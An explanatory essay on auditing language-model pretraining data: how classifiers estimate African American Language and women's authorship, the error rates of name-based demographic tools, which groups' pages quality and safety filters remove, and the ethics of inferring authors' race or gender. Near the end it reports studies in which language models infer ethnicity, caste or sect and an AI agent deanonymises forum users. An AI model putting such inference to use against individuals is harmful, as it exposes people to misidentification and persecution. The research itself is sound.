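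The amount of AAL in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how well the corpus represents AAL speakers. A developer could double the AAL in C4 by adding lyrics sites and brand accounts, but this might make the corpus less representative of how people talk. Datasets built specifically to contain AAL have a similar problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) notes that many of them consist of standard English converted to AAL by rules, a language model or AAL speakers, rather than AAL that occurred naturally. Natural AAL is scarce enough that Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared recent models with 272 interview transcripts and 1.1 million tweets, most of them from 2013.

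### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters that developers have used or considered for pretraining corpora. Some detect English or toxic language, while others score quality, for example by measuring how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or by using a language model's rating. The team drew documents from RedPajama-v2, half with an AAL proportion of at least 0.8 and half with a White-aligned proportion of at least 0.8. They put the filters' scores on a common scale and compared the two groups' averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the White-aligned documents.

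The dialect classifier's errors also weaken this result. In C4, the readers had confirmed as AAL fewer than a third of the documents with an AAL proportion above 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, a filter that rightly rejected lists of rappers would also appear to disfavour AAL. Average scores also don't show how many documents a filter would remove, because that depends on the cut-off a developer chooses.

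A second experiment compared three kinds of AAL: interview transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven filters were more likely to keep the interviews than either the lyrics or the tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The interviews are real speech by AAL speakers, so they avoid the mislabelling problem. But the experiment included no matching interviews in standard English, so it can show only which kinds of AAL the filters keep more often, not whether they are biased against AAL as such. Transcripts of natural speech are also rare online, so the filters have few to keep. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAL's representation more than the filters do.

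### The estimate that women wrote 26.5%

Auditors usually infer authors' gender from their names. Kuntz and Silva (2023) could not do this for GPT-3 because OpenAI has not released the model's training corpus. In *Who Authors the Internet?*, they instead combined OpenAI's published mix of sources with statistics about the people who write, or might write, each kind of text, and estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the corpus.

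| Source | Weight in training | Women's share | Whom the share describes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Average of US patent owners (13%), Wikipedia editors (9%) and news reporters (37%) | 11.4 |
| WebText2 | 22% | 31% | Reddit users | 6.8 |
| Two book collections | 16% | 50% | Authors of recently published books | 8.0 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Wikipedia editors | 0.3 |

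The contributions add up to 26.5, although rounding in OpenAI's figures makes the weights add up to 101%.

The Common Crawl row relies most on unverified assumptions. Kuntz and Silva used patents, Wikipedia and news, weighted equally, to represent the rest because they are the best-represented kinds of site in C4. Yet C4's 25 largest websites supply only about 1% of its text. Kuntz and Silva also had to assume that C4's single snapshot resembles the text OpenAI selected from 41 snapshots, and that a patent's owner wrote the application, when a patent attorney may have done so.

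WebText2 consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The 31% describes those users, and there is no reason to think they wrote most of the pages. OpenAI has never explained what is in the book collections. The 50% is reasonable if the books are recent, but in 1960 women wrote only 18% of published books. The Wikipedia figure dates from 2011 and counts editors, regardless of how much each one wrote.

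Because Common Crawl has a weight of 60%, every 10 points of error in its 19% estimate moves the total by 6 points. If women wrote 35% of the Common Crawl text, the total would be 36%. The general conclusion that women wrote less than half of the text is more reliable than the exact figure. If the other three rows are about right, women would need to have written 58% of the Common Crawl text to bring the total up to half, which seems unlikely. Kuntz and Silva acknowledge the guesswork and present it as evidence of how much OpenAI's secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out.

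### How often name-based tools are wrong

With an open corpus, an auditor could collect authors' names and run them through a tool that guesses gender. The tool relies on a list of people whose gender is on record, such as US birth registrations. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie in the corpus a woman and gets 23% of them wrong. An auditor who needs only a total can get a better estimate by counting each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman. Both methods depend on the Leslies in the corpus resembling those on the list. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States but a man's in Italy, and *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* notes that some names have also changed gender over time.

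Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, compared demographic guesses based on people's names with how those people described themselves. They surveyed people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals, and ran the names of 19,924 of them through four tools that guess gender and four that guess race or ethnicity. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for only 4.6% of people.

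Error rates varied widely around that average. The tool mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese men, partly because a masculine and a feminine Mandarin name can both become "Zhang Wei" in the Latin alphabet, and no tool can then tell them apart. It mislabelled every nonbinary person because it has no label for them. Its error rate for transgender people was 57%, but 92% of the transgender people it mislabelled were also nonbinary. The error rate for transgender men was 8%.

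The tools for race and ethnicity did worse. Even when Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct, the best tool was wrong for 14% of people. Its error rates were below 10% for white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, and between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African scholars. Black and white Americans share many names, a legacy of slavery, so a name is often not enough to tell whether someone is Black or white.

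Adjusting the totals for these errors is difficult. In *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022) tried to compensate for the tools' tendency to miss Black authors. Lockhart and colleagues object that this approach assumes the tools miss all Black authors equally often. In their survey, the tool recognised Black scholars more often if a parent had a PhD than if neither had gone to college. Among Indian scholars, the pattern was reversed.

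Journal articles are also well suited to name-based inference, since academics mostly publish under their real names. Web writers use pseudonyms and nicknames, and many pages belong to organisations and name no author. A tool's performance on one population also doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* cites a Swiss study in which genderize.io left a high proportion of names unclassified, a problem that a later study did not find.

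Whether or not auditors should label strangers this way, such errors have a limited effect on the total for a group as large as women. Suppose that women wrote half of a set of texts, and that a tool mislabels 7% of women and 2% of men, the same ratio that Lockhart and colleagues found. Its estimate of women's share would be 47.5% (0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 2%). For a group that wrote one text in 200, similar error rates would make the estimate useless.

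### The arithmetic of rare groups

A classifier's sensitivity is the proportion of the group's documents that it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of all other documents that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the group wrote a proportion *p* of the corpus, then

*observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)*

where the part before the plus sign is the real cases that the classifier finds, and the part after it is false alarms.

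Suppose a group wrote 0.5% of a corpus of 100,000 documents, and an audit identifies the group's documents using a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The classifier flags 400 of the group's 500 documents and 1,990 (2%) of the other 99,500. The audit's estimate of the group's share is therefore 2.39%, nearly five times the true share. Only about 17% of the flagged documents are by the group, so a researcher who read them to learn about the group would mostly be reading other people's writing.

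An auditor who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

*observed share = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)*

and solving for *p* gives

*p = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

In the example, (2.39% − 2%) ÷ 0.78 = 0.5%, which is correct.

The correction subtracts one small number from another, so a slight error in the assumed specificity changes the result a lot. An auditor who assumed 97% instead of 98% would get (2.39% − 3%) ÷ 0.77, or −0.79%. Assuming 99% would give 1.76%, more than three times the true share. The auditor would know the first result was wrong because a share can't be negative, but the second looks plausible. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% would give 0.57%.

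The auditor has to read many documents to measure the specificity precisely enough. If the auditor checks 1,000 documents from outside the group and finds 20 false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, and the corrected share could be anything from zero to 1.6%. To estimate the share to within about a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would have to check around 100,000 documents.

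The AAL classifier shows how demanding this is in practice. It flags only 0.07% of C4, so its specificity there must be above 99.9%, and the readers still rejected more than half of what they checked. Nobody has measured the specificity more exactly than that, but there is another way to correct the figure. The real cases among the flagged documents are also the group's documents that the classifier found, so

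*observed share × precision = p × sensitivity*

where precision is the proportion of flagged documents that are real cases. If the readers' 42% holds for all the flagged documents in C4, the left-hand side is about 0.03%. The true share then depends on the sensitivity, which is unknown. If the classifier finds half of the AAL documents, their true share is about 0.06%, close to the reported figure. If it finds one in ten, the share is about 0.3%, or four times the reported figure.

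Either way, C4 contains very little AAL. Comparisons between corpora are less reliable, because the precision and sensitivity may differ for each corpus. C4's share of 0.07% is more than twice FineWeb's 0.03%, but more pages listing rappers in C4 could produce the same gap.

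## Tests of whose pages quality and safety filters remove

Researchers can test a filter by running it on documents whose source or subject they already know and comparing the proportion of each group's documents that it removes. This avoids relying on classifiers that guess who wrote a page, which work worst for small groups. The test set can include as many documents from a group with few pages on the web as from any other group.

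Comparing removal rates can mislead, because a group's share of the finished corpus depends on how much of its text survives. If a lenient filter removes 10% of one group's pages and 20% of another's, the second group's removal rate is twice as high, but the ratio of its pages to the first group's falls by only a ninth (80/90). A strict filter that removes 90% and 95% has nearly equal removal rates, but it halves that ratio (5/10).

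### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 was a classifier whose score affected a page's chance of entering the corpus. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, training it to distinguish a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts from a random sample of Common Crawl. The rebuilt version classified 91.7% of the test text correctly.

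They then scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and linked the schools to census data on their neighbourhoods. All the articles belong to one genre and come mainly from teenagers, so differences in scores are easier to trace to background than across the whole web.

In a regression on 968 schools, average scores were higher where homes cost more, more adults had degrees, the school was larger and the county was less rural. Each effect was small. On a scale of 0 to 100, scores were one point higher for each doubling of home values, or for each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the effects can be larger. Based on the published coefficients, a school of 2,000 pupils in a fully urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees, would score about 13 points higher than a school of 250 in a county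 that is 80% rural, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% have degrees. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

An article's topic mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The regression on schools didn't control for topic, so pupils in richer areas may have scored higher partly because they wrote more about politics. Articles from poorer areas would be less likely to enter the corpus either way, but a developer could correct for topic much more easily than for social class.

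The scores were also a poor guide to other kinds of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the candidate was answering. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than fan fiction.

The newspapers all used one company's website template, so the sample leaves out schools with no online paper and schools that built their own sites. The census figures also describe each school's whole neighbourhood, but the pupils who write for the school newspaper may be better off than their classmates.

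### Ten million websites that describe themselves

Lucy and colleagues tested more filters on a much wider range of writers. They searched 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 for English-language sites that had a page with "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in its address. They paired each of these pages with a random page from the same site. They used the "about" page to identify who ran the site and put the random page through the filters.

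Web addresses containing "about-me" or "bio" indicated an individual, and those containing "about-us" an organisation. For plain "about" pages, a classifier used clues such as pronouns and personal names. It identified 7.7 million organisations and 2.6 million individuals. To find out what the individuals did, the team labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to pick out roles that people claim for themselves, as in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". The model found at least one role on 77.7% of individuals' pages.

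Lucy and colleagues located sites with software that picked out place names and used the surrounding words to decide which place each one meant, such as Alexandria in Virginia rather than Egypt. They then assigned each site the country that its page mentioned most. This method found a country for 63.2% of sites, compared with about 10% for country domains. They report an overall accuracy of 91.0%, but 79.46% for sites with a country label. The overall figure is presumably higher because it also counts sites that the software was right to leave unlabelled, so the lower figure is safer for comparing regions.

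The team tested ten filters used for earlier language models. Four were classifiers that compare a page with a source considered high-quality, and a fifth measured how predictable the page was to a model trained on Wikipedia. The sixth was a set of rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, covering features such as length, repetition and common English words. The other four were language detectors. Developers use different cut-offs, so for the filters that give scores, the team simulated two extremes, keeping only the top 10% of pages and removing only the bottom 10%. If a filter treated all roles alike, every percentage in the table below would be about 10%.

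| Source that the classifier treats as high quality | Role kept most often in the top 10% | Role removed most often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |

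Which pages score highest depends on the source a classifier is trained to treat as high quality. A classifier trained on Reddit links gave high scores to pages by people who make games and software, while one trained on Wikipedia gave them to pages by composers and sopranos. Pages by estate agents scored low on both kinds of Reddit-based classifier. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five quality measures, although the relationship was weak. In a regression, topic generally had a stronger effect on scores than region or whether the site belonged to an individual, which is consistent with the result from the school newspapers.

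The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', and the other filters also favoured individuals. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, since organisations can pay for editing. Many organisations' pages are short, repetitive lists of products. The Gopher rules also removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. Some of the fashion pages were probably mostly pictures, which a text corpus can't include.

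Region made less difference to the Gopher rules, which removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Eastern Asian pages were therefore about 7% less likely to be kept than Northern European ones (69/74). Region made more difference to the language detectors. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because many of the Asian sites sell industrial equipment, a topic that scores badly everywhere. But Asia still had the lowest scores from all four detectors after the team controlled for topic and length. Some pages contained Asian names that the detectors mistook for another language, while others gave the same text in English and Chinese. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores.

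These results probably understate the effect of language detectors, because Lucy and colleagues had already dropped every page that one detector rated less than 50% likely to be English. They also tested each filter separately, whereas developers run several in a row. The dataset leaves out people who have no website, including those who write only on social media or in forums. Because most of the sites belong to organisations, even the regional results mostly describe businesses and institutions.

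### Filters for toxic and sexual text

Safety filters look for harmful content, and researchers have mainly tested them on sentences that mention particular groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found people's names in about 100,000 English documents from each of five Common Crawl samples, and looked up the people's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They called people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in the West "post-colonial". The table shows the percentage of mentions removed by five of the seven filters they tried.

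| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs (Hatebase) | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

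The safety filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, while the quality filters did the opposite. The quality filters changed the sample much more, although Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the safety filters' effect on women. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering. By the published rates, the C4 word list lowers their share to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality filter raises it to 24.7%. The word list's effect is also partly intentional, since among Western women the safety filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors.

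The quality filters also did not work as safety filters. The Reddit-based one kept 69.3% of the sentences that a safety filter had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs, on mentions of more groups, including transgender people. The C4 word list, one of the pretraining filters, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a gap in the same direction, but the other three pretraining filters did not. The slur list, for example, flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender ones. The paper's conclusion that "all filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups" is therefore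 too broad.

Even the word list's figures are hard to interpret. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. So 76.8% is the share of already flagged sentences about transgender people that the word list flagged, not the chance that it would flag a random sentence about a transgender person. A gap can appear in this sample even if the word list flags sentences about both groups at the same rate. Suppose it flags 300 out of 10,000 sentences about each group, and the other filters flag another 100 about transgender people and another 320 about cisgender people. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is then 75% for transgender people (300 of 400) and 48% for cisgender people (300 of 620).

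The published rates don't quite match this description of the sample, either. If every sentence had set off at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to 100% or more. For cisgender people they add up to 77.3%, so over a fifth of those sentences must have passed all four filters at the thresholds used for the rates.

The finding may still be right. In the earlier study's unselected samples, the same list removed a higher proportion of mentions of women, and Dodge and colleagues found that it removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people. But there is no comparable base rate for transgender people, and pornography may account for part of the gap. The figures also count mentions of transgender people, not text by transgender authors.

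Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics undergraduates to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove them, weighing the harm of keeping each text against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, so this figure isn't the filters' general error rate. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.46. Some of their reasons conflicted. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, but chose to keep 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible. A larger and more varied group might well make different decisions, though it would probably still object to many of the word list's decisions.

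### What developers gain

Developers filter web text partly because models trained on filtered text usually perform better for the same amount of computing. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on randomly selected text. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports a similar result for German, where a model trained on text that filters had rejected did worst.

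Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found that stricter quality filtering generally raised scores on a set of school science questions. It often made the models worse at predicting the admired text itself. The explanation lies in how such a classifier calculates its score. Given equal amounts of admired text and web text to learn from, an ideal classifier would give a page the score

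*frequency in admired text ÷ (frequency in admired text + frequency in web text)*

where "frequency" means how common that kind of page is. A kind that makes up 4% of both collections scores 0.5. A kind that makes up 1% of the admired text but only 0.1% of the web scores 0.91, although the admired text contains less of it. The filter therefore penalises pages for resembling the rest of the web. This helps with exam questions, but it also works against anyone who writes the way most people write online.

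Stranisci and colleagues cite *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2024), by Longpre and others, for the finding that toxicity filtering makes models produce less unsafe text but lowers their benchmark scores. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same study found that this filtering also makes models worse at recognising toxicity.

The benefit of quality filtering may depend on how much computing power a developer can afford. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of various sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but large models that trained for long enough did best on the unfiltered sample, as measured by how well they predicted three other collections of text. Even documents with their words in random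 order eventually helped. If this holds at full scale, the richest developers would face much less conflict between performance and representation.

However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection could beat training on one standard filtered version only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual approximation (6 × parameters × tokens), this is about a million times what it took to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025. They didn't measure toxic output, so their results are an argument only against quality filters.

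None of these audits compared models trained with and without the removed pages. They measure what filters remove from a corpus, but not how much worse the resulting model serves groups such as estate agents or transgender users. Lucy and colleagues point out that some removals may be welcome, since not everyone wants a company to train on their website.

### Filters in use in 2025 and 2026

The older filters in these tests have partly gone out of use, and many developers now use classifiers trained on a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models built with classifier-based filtering. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a classifier trained on textbooks, instruction data and pages that a language model rated highly.

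Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three educational classifiers they tested scored the rewritten pages higher on average. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at the usual cut-off. The rewriting may have changed some of the content too, but this is still the most direct evidence that style affects a page's chances of passing the filter. This effect may help explain why FineWeb-Edu, which uses one of these classifiers, has so little AAL.

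Developers are extending such classifiers to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that multilingual classifiers adapted from English ones performed as well as classifiers built for many languages from the start, without a bias towards English. The adapted classifiers still apply a standard of quality first defined for English.

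The makers of the best-known chatbots disclose little about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that several, including those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, don't describe any harm filtering. *Olmo 3* (2025) discloses much more. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, removed spam and adult sites with a list of web addresses, then applied rules about length, symbols, repetition and language. These steps left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Blocking adult sites by address should spare health pages that mention sex, which the C4 word list might have removed.

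The developers of Olmo 3 trained its quality classifier on chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum. They sorted pages into 24 broad topics and ranked each page only against others on the same topic, so a page about house inspections was no longer ranked against newspaper articles. They also repeated the highest-ranked pages. In one example from the report, they remove the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and include the top 5% seven times. An audit that counted only removals would miss the effect of this repetition.

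Ranking pages within topics does not determine how much text each topic should supply. The developers decided this by training many small models on different mixes of topics and choosing the mix they expected to produce the best benchmark results. The benchmarks they chose emphasised science, medicine, mathematics and code, and the resulting mix gave much more weight to science and software than the web does. When they changed which abilities the benchmarks emphasised, the best mix changed too.

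## Whether auditors should infer who the authors are

Most tests of filters relied on facts already recorded, such as a school's location or a person's Wikidata entry. Most web pages have no such record, so an auditor who wants to know the authors' race, gender or age has to guess. Some researchers refuse to guess, even when they have the tools to do so.

An auditor can label individual authors, for example by recording that a Black woman probably wrote a particular page, or estimate a group's share of a corpus, for example by reporting that women wrote about 30% of it. Estimates often start from labels, but Kuntz and Silva estimated women's share of GPT-3's corpus from statistics about groups of writers, without looking at individual authors. People who argue about inference often fail to distinguish labeling from estimating, though some of their arguments apply to only one.

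### Reasons not to guess

In *What I Won't Build*, a keynote to language-technology researchers, Tatman (2020) listed the systems she refuses to work on. Besides surveillance and deceptive technology, she named "social category detectors", which infer a user's social category when the user has not volunteered it. One of her four examples was her own 2017 paper on signs of political affiliation on Twitter. Tatman wants developers to ask whether a system should exist, who it could harm, and whether people can choose not to interact with it before they ask the usual question of whether it is equally accurate for all groups. Web authors can't opt out of an audit, since nobody asks them and most will never hear of it.

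Dodge and colleagues cited Tatman when they called determining an author's identity "both infeasible and ethically questionable". Better tools could remove only the first objection. Lucy and colleagues left race and gender out of their study of website creators because people rarely state either on an "about" page and guessing would have added errors. They preferred to extract what people had written about themselves, but they still had to infer whether a site belonged to an individual or an organisation. Their classifier used common pronouns as clues, so it probably mishandled some sites by nonbinary people. Roughly 21 "about" pages mainly used newer pronouns such as "xe".

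Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) make a fuller case in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. They point out that the race people choose on a form can differ from the race strangers perceive them to be, and a classifier assigns one race without their input. The available categories can also be crude. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a common American method, guesses race from a surname and an address. It uses census categories that merge Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders, although health and education researchers have worked to separate them because the merged figures hide disadvantaged subgroups.

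Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about how the data might be used later. In 2019 the US government built a tool that used demographic data and criminal histories to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. The following year, officials began using it to decide which prisoners to send home during the pandemic. Someone could likewise repurpose a list of web authors by race or religion.

Mistakes add to the harm, and as the tests of name-based tools showed, they fall hardest on groups such as Black and nonbinary people.

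### Reasons to measure

No one can show that an imbalance exists, or check whether a remedy worked, without measuring it. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on or close to algorithmic fairness, mostly at technology companies. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had users' gender and age. Outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few had data on race, so most didn't test their products for racial bias. One interviewee at a social media company recalled people asking "Where's race?" about every assessment.

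Some interviewees said that, privacy aside, their employers avoided the question because they feared that evidence of discrimination would expose them to lawsuits if they had no plan to fix it. Staying ignorant can therefore protect a company while harming the people its product serves badly. AI developers have a similar incentive, because outsiders can't easily accuse them of leaving a group out of a corpus when nobody has counted the corpus's authors.

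Despite their doubts, Andrus and Villeneuve give a good example of what missing data can hide. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, local and state records in the United States often omitted patients' race, even though the federal government had asked for it. Until data collection and methods of inference improved, these gaps obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were.

American lenders already infer applicants' race to check for discrimination. The law requires them to record the race of mortgage applicants but bars them in most cases from asking applicants for other kinds of credit. Interviewees said that their institutions instead estimated race from surnames and addresses, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Compliance teams kept the estimates and used them to test finished models, while the engineers never saw anyone's inferred race. Keeping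 the estimates from engineers limited misuse but left them with little idea of how their models affected different groups.

Andrus and colleagues don't conclude that companies should simply collect more demographic data. Later guidance has continued to look for responsible ways to collect it, partly because governments increasingly expect developers to find and address bias, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024) notes. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Non-Use* observes that almost all proposed methods for finding and addressing bias need this data.

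This argument is weaker for training corpora than for loans. Auditors didn't have to label any authors to find that C4's blocklist removes a lot of AAL, or that GPT-3's filter favoured newspapers from richer areas. But to detect a filter that disadvantages women or Black authors who write standard English, someone has to know or estimate who wrote the pages.

### Labels and totals

The reasons for measuring who wrote a corpus mostly support reporting totals. "Women wrote 30% of this corpus" describes an imbalance, and publishing a guess about each author would add nothing to it. Researchers do need correct labels for a small sample to check their method, but they can ask the people in that sample how they identify.

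Consent is harder to settle. Some practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought that group-level inference might resolve some concerns about consent and dignity. This seems right for an estimate like Kuntz and Silva's, which involves no information about individual authors. It is only partly right if a program labels every author and then adds up the labels, because a file of guesses about real people exists until somebody deletes it. Discarding each guess as soon as the program counts it would reduce the risk, but the authors still wouldn't have agreed to be labeled.

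The objection to imposed categories applies to totals too. A program that recognises only men and women leaves nonbinary authors out of both its labels and its totals. Totals can also expose a group without naming anyone. A table showing which forums a persecuted minority writes on would be useful to a hostile government, so it matters how finely auditors break down the figures they publish.

Labelling individuals and estimating a group's share differ most in their errors, as Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) showed in *Who Gets Counted?*. They tested tools on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, a quarter of whom were Black. One tool, pyethnicity, uses only names and correctly labelled 64% of the Black voters. Yet adding up its probabilities for all the voters gave an estimated Black share of 24.7%. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, was right about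 89% of the voters it labelled, but it refused or failed to label three-quarters of the Black voters. Its labels implied a Black share of 9.7%.

A tool can be bad at labelling people and good at counting them, or the reverse, and an accurate count doesn't make its other estimates accurate. In the sample, the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 53 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The same pyethnicity probabilities put the difference at only 21 points, because they split each person across several groups and so made the groups look more alike. An auditor comparing the opinions in Black and white authors' text could underestimate the difference in the same way. BIRDiE, a statistical method that models race and party together, came much closer, at 54 points when it used surnames and counties.

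Inference would be harder for a web corpus than for the voter sample, in which everyone had a full name on record and a quarter of the people were Black. If a group wrote only one page in 200, false positives could again far outnumber correct identifications.

### What language models can infer

Language models are already competitive with specialised tools at inferring ethnicity from names. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) reports up to 84.7% accuracy on voters from Florida and North Carolina, compared with 68.2% for BISG, a specialised tool. The models also inferred caste from Indian land records with 74.0% accuracy and religious sect from Lebanese voter records with 64.3%. These inferences are wrong too often to be trusted for any one person, but they are still accurate enough to worry people whose caste or sect can put them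 in danger.

Some of the models' apparent advantage comes from skipping difficult names. Haiku labelled only half of the voters whom Pipal and colleagues scored for accuracy. Among the voters whom both Haiku and pyethnicity labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time and Haiku 89.3%.

Text without a name reveals much less, at least in small amounts. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models guess the traits of 1,000 Twitter users from single posts, and compared the guesses with the users' survey answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got race right 79% of the time, but guessing "white" for everyone would have been equally accurate, because 79% of the users were white.

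| Author's own description | Authors whose race Claude identified |
|---|---|
| White | 96% |
| Hispanic | 22% |
| Black | 17% |
| Mixed, Asian or other | 0–3% |

Claude did somewhat better on gender, scoring 69%, compared with 54% for always giving the most common answer. It beat that baseline by only four points on political ideology and did not beat it on six other traits. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer for at least 76% of posts on every trait.

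The posts averaged only 92 characters, so these results probably understate what a model could infer from a long web page. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even simple classifiers often beat a naive guess on Reddit comments, with gender and age easier to predict than personality. But models also seem to rely on stereotypes and obvious clues. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes six leading models misjudging writers' ages in three texts chosen because their style didn't fit the writer's age. Three texts are too few to show how common such errors are. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models that browsed profiles appeared to infer gender mainly from users' names, and one classified no account as female.

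A person's whole posting history can reveal their name as well as their gender. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The team summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, and people who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying very hard to stay anonymous. But the agent also appears to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect them.

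Linking a person's texts increases the risk of identifying them, because a city named in one post and an employer named in another can together point to one individual. An auditor who scores pages separately, without grouping them by author, creates less of this risk but has less evidence about who the authors are.

More accurate inference strengthens both sides of the argument. It makes totals more reliable and mislabels fewer people, which weakens the objection about errors. It also makes a leaked file of labels more dangerous, because more of the labels are true. A guess about somebody's sexuality can hurt them whether it is right or wrong, and greater accuracy doesn't mean they have consented to it.

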